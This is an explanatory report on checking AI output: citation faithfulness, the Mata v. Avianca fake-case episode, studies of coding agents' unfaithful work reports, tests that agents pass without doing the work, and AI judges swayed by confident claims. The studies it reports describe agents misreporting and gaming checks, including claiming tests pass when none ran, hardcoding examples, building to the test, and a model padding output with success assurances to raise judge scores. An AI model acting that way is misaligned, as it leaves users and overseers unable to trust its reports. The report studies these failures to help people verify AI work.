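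Developers also don't require balance in every answer. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI does not count one-sided coverage as bias if the user asked for one side. These rules are sensible, but the first depends on judging whether a consensus exists, and a model that wrongly assumes one will dismiss a serious objection in a few words.

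A response can dismiss an objection briefly if it states a fact that settles the objection and that the reader can check. For example, "Fire engines can still enter, because the posts lower by remote control and the fire service has approved the plan" needs no further argument, but "Experts have addressed this concern" gives the reader nothing to check. A response can also be brief about an objection that would not change the decision even if it were correct, such as a slightly higher price for the road signs.

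A single fact cannot settle a disagreement about values. If closing a street would make it safer for children but reduce some shopkeepers' income, the council has to decide how much each matters. A response that dismisses the shopkeepers in half a sentence makes that choice for the council. The response should set out the choice, even if it then firmly recommends one option.

None of the criteria require equal space or a cautious conclusion. In the *New York Times* debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the essays models wrote from the question alone. The argued paragraph about the street has only a few sentences on the shopkeepers, and better sales figures could have justified rejecting their objection outright.

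## Do the cited sources show that the research was done?

When a model tells a borrower, "According to the bank's fee schedule, early repayment costs 1%," it implies that it looked up the fee. The bank may have no such schedule, or the schedule may give a different fee. The model may also never have opened the schedule, or it may have opened it but taken the figure from somewhere else. A reader needs different evidence to rule out each of these possibilities.

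| Question | What settles it | What doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Finding it on the bank's own website | A convincing title or link in the response |
| Does it support the claim? | The passage that gives the fee | A page on the right topic |
| Did the model open it? | A log, if there is one | An accurate summary, which could come from training |
| Did it shape the answer? | Changing the fee in a copy and asking again | A citation that agrees with the answer |

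A borrower who only wants to know the fee needs only the passage that states it. Whether the model opened and used the fee schedule matters when the borrower relies on the research as a whole, for example by trusting that the model would have noticed other charges.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it made some up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing that cited them in March 2023 without reading any of the cases.

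According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several either and ordered copies, and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began with one man's death and then described an airline refusing to let a different man board. Its volume and page number belonged to an unrelated case. The excerpt also cited several real cases that did not contain the quoted words or had nothing to do with the point, so a reader who only confirmed that those cases existed would have missed the problem.

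Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)* (Lat, 2023) quotes its reply that the case was real and available in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that this reply had reassured him before he submitted the cases. He later said that he had asked only after Judge Castel raised the possibility of sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT. Castel found that the conflicting accounts undermined Schwartz's credibility, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

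It is therefore unclear whether the reply misled Schwartz, but it was useless as a check. ChatGPT could not look the case up, so it would probably have answered "yes" whether or not the case was real. The only useful part of the reply was the names of two databases where a person could search. A current model with a search tool can do better if it finds the text and links to it, but the reader still has to open the link.

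### What courts have required since

Many courts now require a person to vouch for the sources. National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) describes a Florida rule, in effect since June 2026, that requires everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, to state that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." If this is untrue, the court can strike the document or dismiss the case. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges require independent verification of any AI-generated citations and evidence. National Law Review's *Citation Not Found* reports that the most common kind of rule in New York County requires lawyers to certify either that they did not use AI or that they reviewed its output for accuracy.

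Federal appeals courts have taken a similar position. *Is it real or is it AI?* (Straight Arrow News) reports that the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over filings with more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations. The judges wrote that a lawyer should have personally "read and verified" every citation in a filing. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, November 2026) reported that the Tenth Circuit had made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI. A lawyer can comply with such rules without knowing which sources the AI opened. This is reasonable, since a court needs to know whether the authorities are real and relevant, not how anyone found them.

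There is little evidence that AI disclosure rules have worked. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* argues that they have not, because courts and opposing lawyers in the United States have caught over 1,500 cases of AI hallucination in three years, more than 650 of them in 2026. But lawyers now use AI more and judges look harder for fakes, so measuring the rules' effect would require comparing courts that have such a rule with similar courts that don't.

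The article's stronger argument is that a new certificate adds little because federal rules already made lawyers responsible for what they sign. LoDuca had read his filing only for style when he declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. A lawyer can sign a certificate without checking anything, just as a model can claim a check it never made. Opposing lawyers often catch invented citations, but not always. In a Mississippi case, both sides filed them, and the judge sanctioned all four lawyers and cancelled the trial.

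### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the source also influenced the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite whichever search result agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the model would have answered "Berlin" whatever the page contained. The paper calls this *post-rationalisation*.

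This does no harm in the case of Berlin. But suppose a model has learned in training that early repayment usually costs 1%, retrieves five pages about the bank's loans, and cites the only one that agrees, while the other four give 3%. The borrower will find the figure on the cited page, but the research could not have changed the answer, because the model chose the source to fit it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same risk in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on.

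To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

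Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they planted nothing. When the model had already cited the passage elsewhere in its answer, it cited that passage in every control run, and planting the phrase lowered the share to between 79% and 90%. A high raw figure for such passages can therefore be meaningless. Whether this undermines the 55% figure depends on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched citations to statements. For relevant but uncited passages, planting the phrase moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set of web questions.

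In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. That was a poor citation, but the model may have used the altered passage, which now appeared to support the answer. The experiment shows that matching words attract citations, but not that the original answer came from memory.

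In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested memory more directly by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one in all the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that still gave the true answer must have remembered it, because the passages no longer contained it. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation.

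An automatic checker that compared answers with passages could not identify the answers that came from memory, even though the altered passages contradicted them. A person who opened the passage would have seen a different date. But in everyday use, the AI's memory and the passage often agree, and then even a careful reader can't tell which one the answer came from.

These rates depend on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. In some of those cases, the model may have sensibly refused to accept an absurd date. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and objected that the source seemed wrong, as a good researcher would.

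A reader can run this test on any document they supply. In the loan example, they could change the fee from 1% to 1.5% throughout a copy of the schedule and ask the same question in a new session. If the response still gives 1% and cites the schedule, the figure came from somewhere else. The change should be small enough to be plausible. The test doesn't help much with pages the model finds on the web, because the reader can't edit them.

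Better answers do not guarantee more faithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about seven percentage points.

### What audits of citations have found

Most audits check only whether the cited page supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models produced while researching biomedical questions, counting only citations to real sources. An AI judge found that 37.4% of the sources supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The first judge's figure was 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, 20.2% for Qwen3.6, and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1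 had only 97 citations to real sources.

Nearly all the citations from DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 existed, so confirming that a source is real would have caught few of their faults. Readers are most likely to meet citations from the large middle group. For example, a paper may report an effect in mice while the response describes an effect in patients.

The share of citations found to be unsupported depends heavily on the checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied five automatic checkers to the same AI-written answers about scientific papers, and the share ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 pairs of claims and passages labelled by people, the most lenient checker passed 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o passed only 8% of the unsupported claims but rejected more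 than half of the supported ones. A pass from GPT-4o was therefore stronger evidence that a claim was supported (a likelihood ratio of about 5.8, against 2.0 for the lenient checker), but its rejections were often wrong. Figures from two audits are comparable only if both used the same checker in the same way.

A citation can also be real but off topic. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the real citations from a research agent called InternAgent-1.5 came from unrelated fields, while none of the 894 citations from a competing system were invented. These results need independent confirmation because they come from the competing system's developers.

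A report that makes thirty claims but has only one citation scores 100% for citation accuracy if that citation is correct. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research tools, therefore also measures thoroughness, which is the number of accurate citations divided by the number that the report's sources could have supported. Asking a model to review its work can also remove citations. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that 68% of the reports from one research agent, Sonar DR, had no citations after the agent reflected on its draft. A reader who asks for a source check should therefore keep the first version.

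The figures from *OpenBioRQ* and Goo and colleagues are for openly available models, and commercial research tools may do better or worse. Even a complete log of the pages an agent opened would not show which claims those pages support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence.

### When the source is real but unreliable

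A cited page can contain the claim and still be worthless as evidence. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was investigating. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. One question was whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies. The links it cited led to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

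Full Fact did not give the total number of answers it assessed, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. It used the companies' developer interfaces, which OpenAI said did not reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. These are fair objections to using the trial to rank products, but the fake articles are still poor sources. A palace statement or a report by an established news organisation would be better evidence for a claim about the king, and several links that repeat one story don't count as independent sources.

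### Ten minutes with the sources

Ten minutes is enough to check the claims that matter most:

1. **Choose the claims (one minute).** Pick two or three that would change the decision if they were false. For a borrower who plans to repay early, the repayment fee is one of them.
2. **Open the sources (two minutes).** Follow each link or search for the title, and confirm that the name, publisher and date match the citation. Do not ask the model whether the source is real.
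3. **Find the passages (four minutes).** Search each page for the figure or an unusual word from the claim. Compare whom the passage is about, what period it covers, and how certain it is.
4. **Look for what the response left out (three minutes).** Read the sentences around each passage for exceptions, then search once for a source that disagrees.

Suppose the bank's schedule exists and contains this line: "Early repayment costs 1% of the amount repaid in the last five years of the term and 3% before that." A search for "1%" finds the figure, but only someone who reads the whole sentence will notice that a borrower who repays 50,000 euros after three years will pay 1,500 euros, not 500.

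If the passage isn't on the cited page, the reader should treat the claim as unsupported, though it may still be true. They can ask the model for the exact wording and its location, but they should then search the page for those words, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as it can invent a case.

Finding three correct citations is weak evidence that the rest are correct. If 16% of a report's citations point to the wrong paper, a reader who checks three at random has only about a 41% chance of finding an error. It is better to check the most important claims than a random selection, and to rely only on the claims checked. An invented source is more serious than a misread one, because the model cannot have consulted it. A reader who finds an invented source should check every other source that the decision depends on, or do the research again.

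## Did an agent do the work its report describes?

The borrower might also read, "I built the repayment table in a spreadsheet, and the totals match." Building a table happens outside the chat, so the borrower can open the spreadsheet and see that the table exists. It is harder to see whether the agent compared the totals.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's session. The *plan* is the agent's statement of what it will do, and the *work report* is its message telling the user what it did and what resulted. The model writes both like any other text, so they can include steps that never happened. The third record, the *log*, is the only one that doesn't depend on the model's account, because the surrounding software writes it.

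In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass," but the log contained only commands that read files or searched them for text. In another, the agent reported sending its changes to the project's shared copy, but the log showed only that it had edited files and listed the changes.

A log also has limits, because the model chooses which commands to run and can cut down their output. If an agent creates a file that says "all totals match", the log proves that it created the file, not that the totals match. The borrower should look for an action that calculated both totals, then read the result.

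### How common unfaithful reports are

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked work reports against logs from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which left 435. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the earlier conversation and log, and another verified the labels. They called a claim *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established.

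Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were faithful. Judging by the researchers' accuracy figures for an automatic detector, about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful.

Wilson's formula gives an interval of 33% to 42% around the 37% share of affected reports, but most of the uncertainty comes from sources other than chance. The developers in SWE-chat chose to record their sessions and worked in public projects, so the sample leaves out private company code. Abandoned sessions may be missing as well. Each session contributed only one report, however many it contained. The researchers also left some claims unresolved, and these could hide further problems. Yang and colleagues therefore present the 37% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all coding agents. An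 unfaithful claim can still be true, for example if an agent reports that a page works after testing only half of it and the other half works too.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. That percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions, and excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

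Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent overall, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Agents didn't necessarily misreport more often, since a share can grow while the number falls. The growth in share was not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents that developers run from a command line.

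Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *AgentSWE* and found a lower rate. They had coding agents build or improve other agents, then checked the final reports for claims of completion that the records contradicted. They found such claims in 6 of 42 reports on building an agent and 3 of 19 on improving one, or about 15% altogether. None of these nine reports admitted partial failure, so an admitted gap is a modestly good sign, although nine cases are too few to establish a rule.

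In all of these studies, false reports were common enough to be worth checking for, but the studies are not fully independent. Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and over a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed also came from it. All of the studies looked at coding agents, so the rates may be different for agents that book travel or answer email.

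### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted the claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. The set probably overrepresents mistakes that users notice easily, such as a feature that doesn't work.

**Overstated success** accounted for 69.3% of the claims. In one case, an agent tried to repair a plugin, or add-on, that had stopped a program from starting. It tested the plugin only with a *mock client*, a simple stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the program should start normally, but it still hung when the user tried it.

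In another case, an agent had to update a *pull request*, a proposal to add a set of changes to a project. It combined the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, sent the result to a *branch* (a separate line of work on a project), and reported "Done." The pull request had not changed, because it drew on a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the project.

**Misreported observations** made up 13.3%. One agent ran a *linter*, a program that scans code for errors and untidy formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The agent saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." But that line means only that the linter changed nothing, and it can appear even when the linter has found problems. A later check did find a formatting error.

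**Faulty technical explanations** made up 12.4%. When an app played no sound, a helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In the final report, this became a statement that the component "doesn't carry audio data", though nothing in the session had distinguished this cause from other possible ones. Someone who believed it could have spent hours replacing a working component.

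**Misattributed evidence** made up 8.3%. After sending a fix, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but its output showed an older version, which was still running. The new version had not started.

In most of these cases, the agent had done real work and had a real result, so a log full of activity or a passing test doesn't prove that the report is accurate. For each category, Yang and colleagues propose a question that a reviewer can ask before accepting the work. The table puts their questions in simpler words and applies them to the cases above.

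| Category | Question before accepting | What would have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | Which required results has the agent established, and under what conditions? | Starting the real program, or opening the pull request |
| Misreported observation | What does the record actually show? | The linter's full output |
| Faulty explanation | What supports this cause over the others? | A test that changes only the suspected component |
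| Misattributed evidence | Does the evidence belong to this item and this version? | The version named in the health check |

Asking these questions about every sentence would take too long. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that determine what someone will accept, put into use or build on, and checking routinely instead of waiting for a reason to be suspicious. After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user messages (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6).

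### What a report leaves out

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and measured how much the reports omitted in 5,115 of them. On average, a work report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

This sounds worse than it is. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Because the method matched each claim to at most one action, four claims could cover only 7% of 59 actions. If an agent edited twelve files and reported "I updated all twelve files", the method would count one edit as mentioned and eleven as omitted, although the reader would know about all twelve.

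A report can also leave things out without being false. "I corrected the formula and ran the tests" can be true even if it doesn't mention the forty times the agent opened a file, and a much longer report could list every action and still misstate the result. A short report is hardly a warning sign, because reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

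It matters more which actions are missing. A reader should know about a failed test, a deleted file or a safety check that the agent switched off. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a whole folder. Searching a log for such commands and for error messages leaves far fewer entries to read.

The researchers also tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it. They reduced each record to a series of action types, such as reading, editing and running a command. They then counted how many steps of the report also appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

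drift = (report steps matching the plan − report steps matching the log) / all report steps

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests. If it reports reading, editing and testing, all three steps match the plan but only two match the log, so the drift is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33. A positive number means the report matches the plan more closely than the work.

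Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan more closely than the log. Drift was higher in sessions where the agent had departed further from its plan (correlation 0.55), but this partly follows from the definition. Drift can be positive only if the agent skipped or reordered a planned step, because otherwise any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, and it concerns the order of steps, not whether the claims are true. Still, if the agent stated a plan, the reader can quickly check the log for each planned step that the report describes as done.

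### Why a passing test may show little

Suppose a bank's website has a loan calculator that always uses a 25-year term. A customer who enters the 20-year loan from the earlier examples sees a payment of 1,056 euros instead of 1,212. The bank asks an agent to fix this, and the agent replies, "Fixed. All tests pass, and the new version is live."

A software test runs part of a program and checks the result. The check can be an *assertion*, which compares the result with an expected value and reports an error if they differ. But an agent can write a test file that only prints the payment. That file would print 1,056 and finish without an error, so the run would look successful unless someone read the number and knew it was wrong.

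Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found that agents write many more print statements than assertions in their tests. They examined models' attempts to solve 500 reported problems in real software projects. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a problem it went on to solve, the files contained an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. All five models in this comparison wrote more print statements than assertions. Printed values can't make a test fail, though they may still have helped the models understand the program.

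The researchers also changed the instructions for four models, asking two of them to write new test files and two not to. The number of problems solved did not change significantly for any model. GPT-5.2 solved 359 of the 500 either way, although 27 problems went from unsolved to solved and another 27 from solved to unsolved. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer when told not to write test files, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The experiment shows that a new test file is little reason to think that the agent solved the problem, but not that testing is useless, because the models could still run the projects' existing tests. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better tests.

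An agent's tests can also contain the same mistake as its code, just as recalculating a loan payment with the same wrong term gives the same wrong answer. *FeatureArc* (2026) compares agents' own tests with hidden ones on software features that change over several stages. When an agent's own final test passed, the work passed the hidden tests in only 52.7% of stages. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%, and agents rarely noticed the earlier failure. In 228 of 1,304 failures, the problem was narrower. The agent's code was incompatible with the hidden tests, often because a name or a type of value differed from what the tests required.

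Tests that somebody else wrote avoid this problem, but an agent can pass them without delivering what the user wanted. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a *library*, a component that other programs can reuse. The agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Their 222 tests operated the table on a demonstration page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run these tests while it worked, though it saw only their names and whether they passed.

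Eleven of those twelve runs scored 221 or 222. The other scored 161, and in that run the agent never ran the tests. But in seven of the twelve, the agent had written at least one major function, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, where other programs couldn't reuse it. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single file of 1,758 lines. It reported that it had implemented the table and that 222 tests had passed. The number was roughly right, since the researchers counted 221, but GPT-5.5 had not produced the library the user asked for.

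Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem with a form of removal test. They replaced the library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library could not have been resizing the columns. In a Claude run whose demonstration page did use the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

The tests still helped. In four of its six runs with them, Claude delivered a working library with a perfect score. The agent also built real libraries without the tests, but scored only 148 to 189. The experiment covers a single task, so we don't know how often agents do this on other tasks.

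Good results on known examples can mislead in the same way. In *AgentSWE*, each agent could test what it built on two example cases before the researchers tested it on six new ones. Eleven of the agents' creations scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One had the two examples written into its code, so it could pass them without being able to handle any others.

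### Evidence to ask for

"Tests pass", "fixed" and "deployed" are different claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The bank could have a correct calculator that customers can't access yet, or a deployed update that changes nothing.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "Tests pass" | The command, its full output, the version tested, and how many tests ran, failed or were skipped | The last line of the output |
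| "Fixed" | The original problem on the old version, its absence on the new one under the same conditions, and a test that fails without the fix | An edited file or a program that starts |
| "Deployed" | The version number that the live service returns, and the customer's calculation repeated on the live page | A successful upload, or a health check that names no version |

Each item rules out a particular error. The command shows which tests the agent chose to run. The full output would have exposed the linter's missing lines, and the version would have shown that the health check ran on an old release. The conditions include whether the test used the real program or a stand-in, and which settings and data it used.

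A test that fails without the fix is the best evidence that the change did something. It resembles planting an error, except that the error is the one the user complained about:

1. Run the new test on the version from before the change. It should fail because the calculator returns 1,056 and the test expects 1,212.
2. Run the same test on the new version. It should pass.
3. Run the older tests on the new version to see whether the change broke anything else.
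4. Try a loan that the agent has not seen. For 100,000 euros at 3% over 10 years, the payment should be about 966 euros.

The test should fail on the old version because the payment is wrong. If it fails because a file is missing, that failure isn't evidence that the test can detect the wrong payment. The expected value must also come from somewhere other than the agent's code, such as a repayment table the bank has already issued.

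A manager who can't read code can still ask the agent to carry out these steps. The results should come from the log or the testing program, because an agent can type "1 test failed" into its reply without running anything. The manager should also ask what the agent has not checked. The answer should be specific enough for someone to act on, such as "I tested the calculator on my copy but not on the live website", rather than a general "Let me know if you run into any issues."

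If a product doesn't show a log, the user can look for a trace that the agent did not write, such as the hotel's confirmation of a booking or the message in the "Sent" folder. If there is no such trace and the user can't inspect the result directly, the user can't tell whether the claim is true.

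## Who should apply the checklist, a person or another model?

A reader who applies the whole checklist of questions from the previous sections to a long response may spend more time than the response saved. One remedy is to give the checklist to an *AI judge*, a language model used to assess a language model's output. But "this looks correct" is itself a stated check, whether it comes from an AI judge or a human reviewer, so the reader needs to know how often that judge or reviewer passes something that is wrong.

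### Judges that take the agent's word

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether agents' logs supported the claims in their work reports. Simple rules settled many of the claims, for example by finding a named file in the log, and a model judged the rest. To test the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without looking at its verdicts. They found no support for 63 of these claims, but the model had passed 37 of the 63, a false pass rate of 59%. It had also passed 29 of the 36 supported claims, or 81%. The model was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to pass a supported claim as an unsupported one.

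The sample contained only claims that the rules could not settle, so it was probably harder than average. Many claims were also borderline. In an earlier round of coding that allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of the judgements were "partial". But borderline cases alone would not explain why so many more of the model's errors favoured the agent. It credited 37 unsupported claims and rejected only 7 supported ones. Because the model failed its test, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich were right to draw no conclusions from its verdicts.

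Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined one possible reason for such leniency. In a *false success*, an agent claims to have completed a task when it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Five models read about 200 customer service sessions, roughly half false successes and half real ones, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored each model by how often it rated a random false success as more doubtful than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions tried, even when given the full task specification.

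Advani's explanation is that confident closing messages sway the judges. Three judges rated sessions with these messages 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than sessions in which the agent admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. Advani tested the effect of wording more directly in a preliminary experiment that changed only the wording. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style flipped the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

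Advani also reports judge scores near or below 0.5 on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but these are weak evidence against the judges because every session in that comparison had failed. The groups differed in whether the agent had claimed success or recorded a failure, so a judge that correctly marked every session as incomplete would have scored 0.5.

A much simpler program did better on the customer service sessions. It learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to appear in false successes, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of sessions, it caught 72% of the false successes. The best judge caught 13% at the same setting, but the comparison is unfair because nearly half of the judge's sessions were false successes, so flagging 10% of the sessions could not have caught much more than a fifth of the false successes.

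Likelihood ratios allow a fairer comparison. By Advani's figures, a flag from the program multiplied the odds of a false success by about 13, while a flag from the best judge multiplied them by less than 2. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, because only about 7% of its sessions were false successes. The program also depends on the vocabulary of the setting it was trained on. It scored below 0.7 when it was trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

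Training against a judge can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy. Some judges are harder to fool. In another test they cite, a fixed persuasive reply that didn't mention the task won fewer than 1% of comparisons.

### Generic and specific criteria

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is told to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 work reports and the records of the sessions that produced them, and had it look for unfaithful claims in two ways. First, they asked it an open question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Second, they used a detector built on the same model and guided by the four kinds of unfaithful claim described in the previous section. The detector had to identify each checkable claim, compare it with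 the records, and give its evidence.

| | Guided detector | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Unfaithful claims passed (*b*) | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| Faithful claims passed (*a*) | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass (*a*/*b*) | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Share of passed claims that were unfaithful | 3.3% | 9.8% |

The detector caught more unfaithful claims and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a button to load more entries. The detector flagged this discrepancy, which asking the open question did not reveal. The detector was sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had confirmed that the file existed, although the command normally creates that file.

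Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the list of error types. Going through a report claim by claim and citing evidence might help just as much without the list. Testing this would require running the same procedure with and without it.

Liu and colleagues compared generic with specific criteria when they scored the mathematical modelling reports described earlier. Their generic rubric had broad headings such as problem analysis and modelling rigour. For the specific version, a model divided each contest problem into subtasks and wrote criteria for every stage of each subtask. Experts then reviewed these criteria. On the radar problem, a specific criterion could be whether every estimated position comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

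Liu and colleagues measured agreement with human experts using the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and about 0 when they agree no better than chance. The correlation was 0.673 for the specific criteria and 0.012 for the generic rubric. Scores from the generic rubric were mostly between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, even for reports with clear faults.

That contrast is probably too large. The experts, three students who had won medals in modelling contests, scored the reports with the same specific criteria that the automatic method used, which favours that method. The coefficient also penalises a rubric for being consistently too generous, so it could have been low even if the generic rubric had ranked the reports correctly but given each one three points too many. The clustering of the generic scores is better evidence against them, because readers can't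 use a score that hardly varies to decide which report to distrust.

Agreement with human ratings is also less informative when those ratings are unreliable. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have adopted AI judges too quickly, partly because the human ratings used to validate them are often inconsistent. Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. Later studies compared AI judges with those ratings, but some changed or omitted the definition of fluency, and they used scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions. A model has more room to do this when the checklist asks "Is the analysis rigorous?" than when it asks "Does the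 report give the number of tests that failed?"

Adding a checklist to the instructions does not always help. Advani told judges to verify five completion criteria before answering, and the best score stayed at 0.576. Yang and colleagues used a newer model, judged single claims instead of whole sessions, and required evidence for each verdict. Any of these differences could explain why they had more success. Requiring evidence also gives the user a specific line of the log to look up.

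### People miss errors too

A person can make checks that a judge confined to a transcript cannot, such as opening the shopping basket or calling the bank, but people don't always make them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family with two young children would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In another session, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a basket and believed it, although the basket in the browser contained only two.

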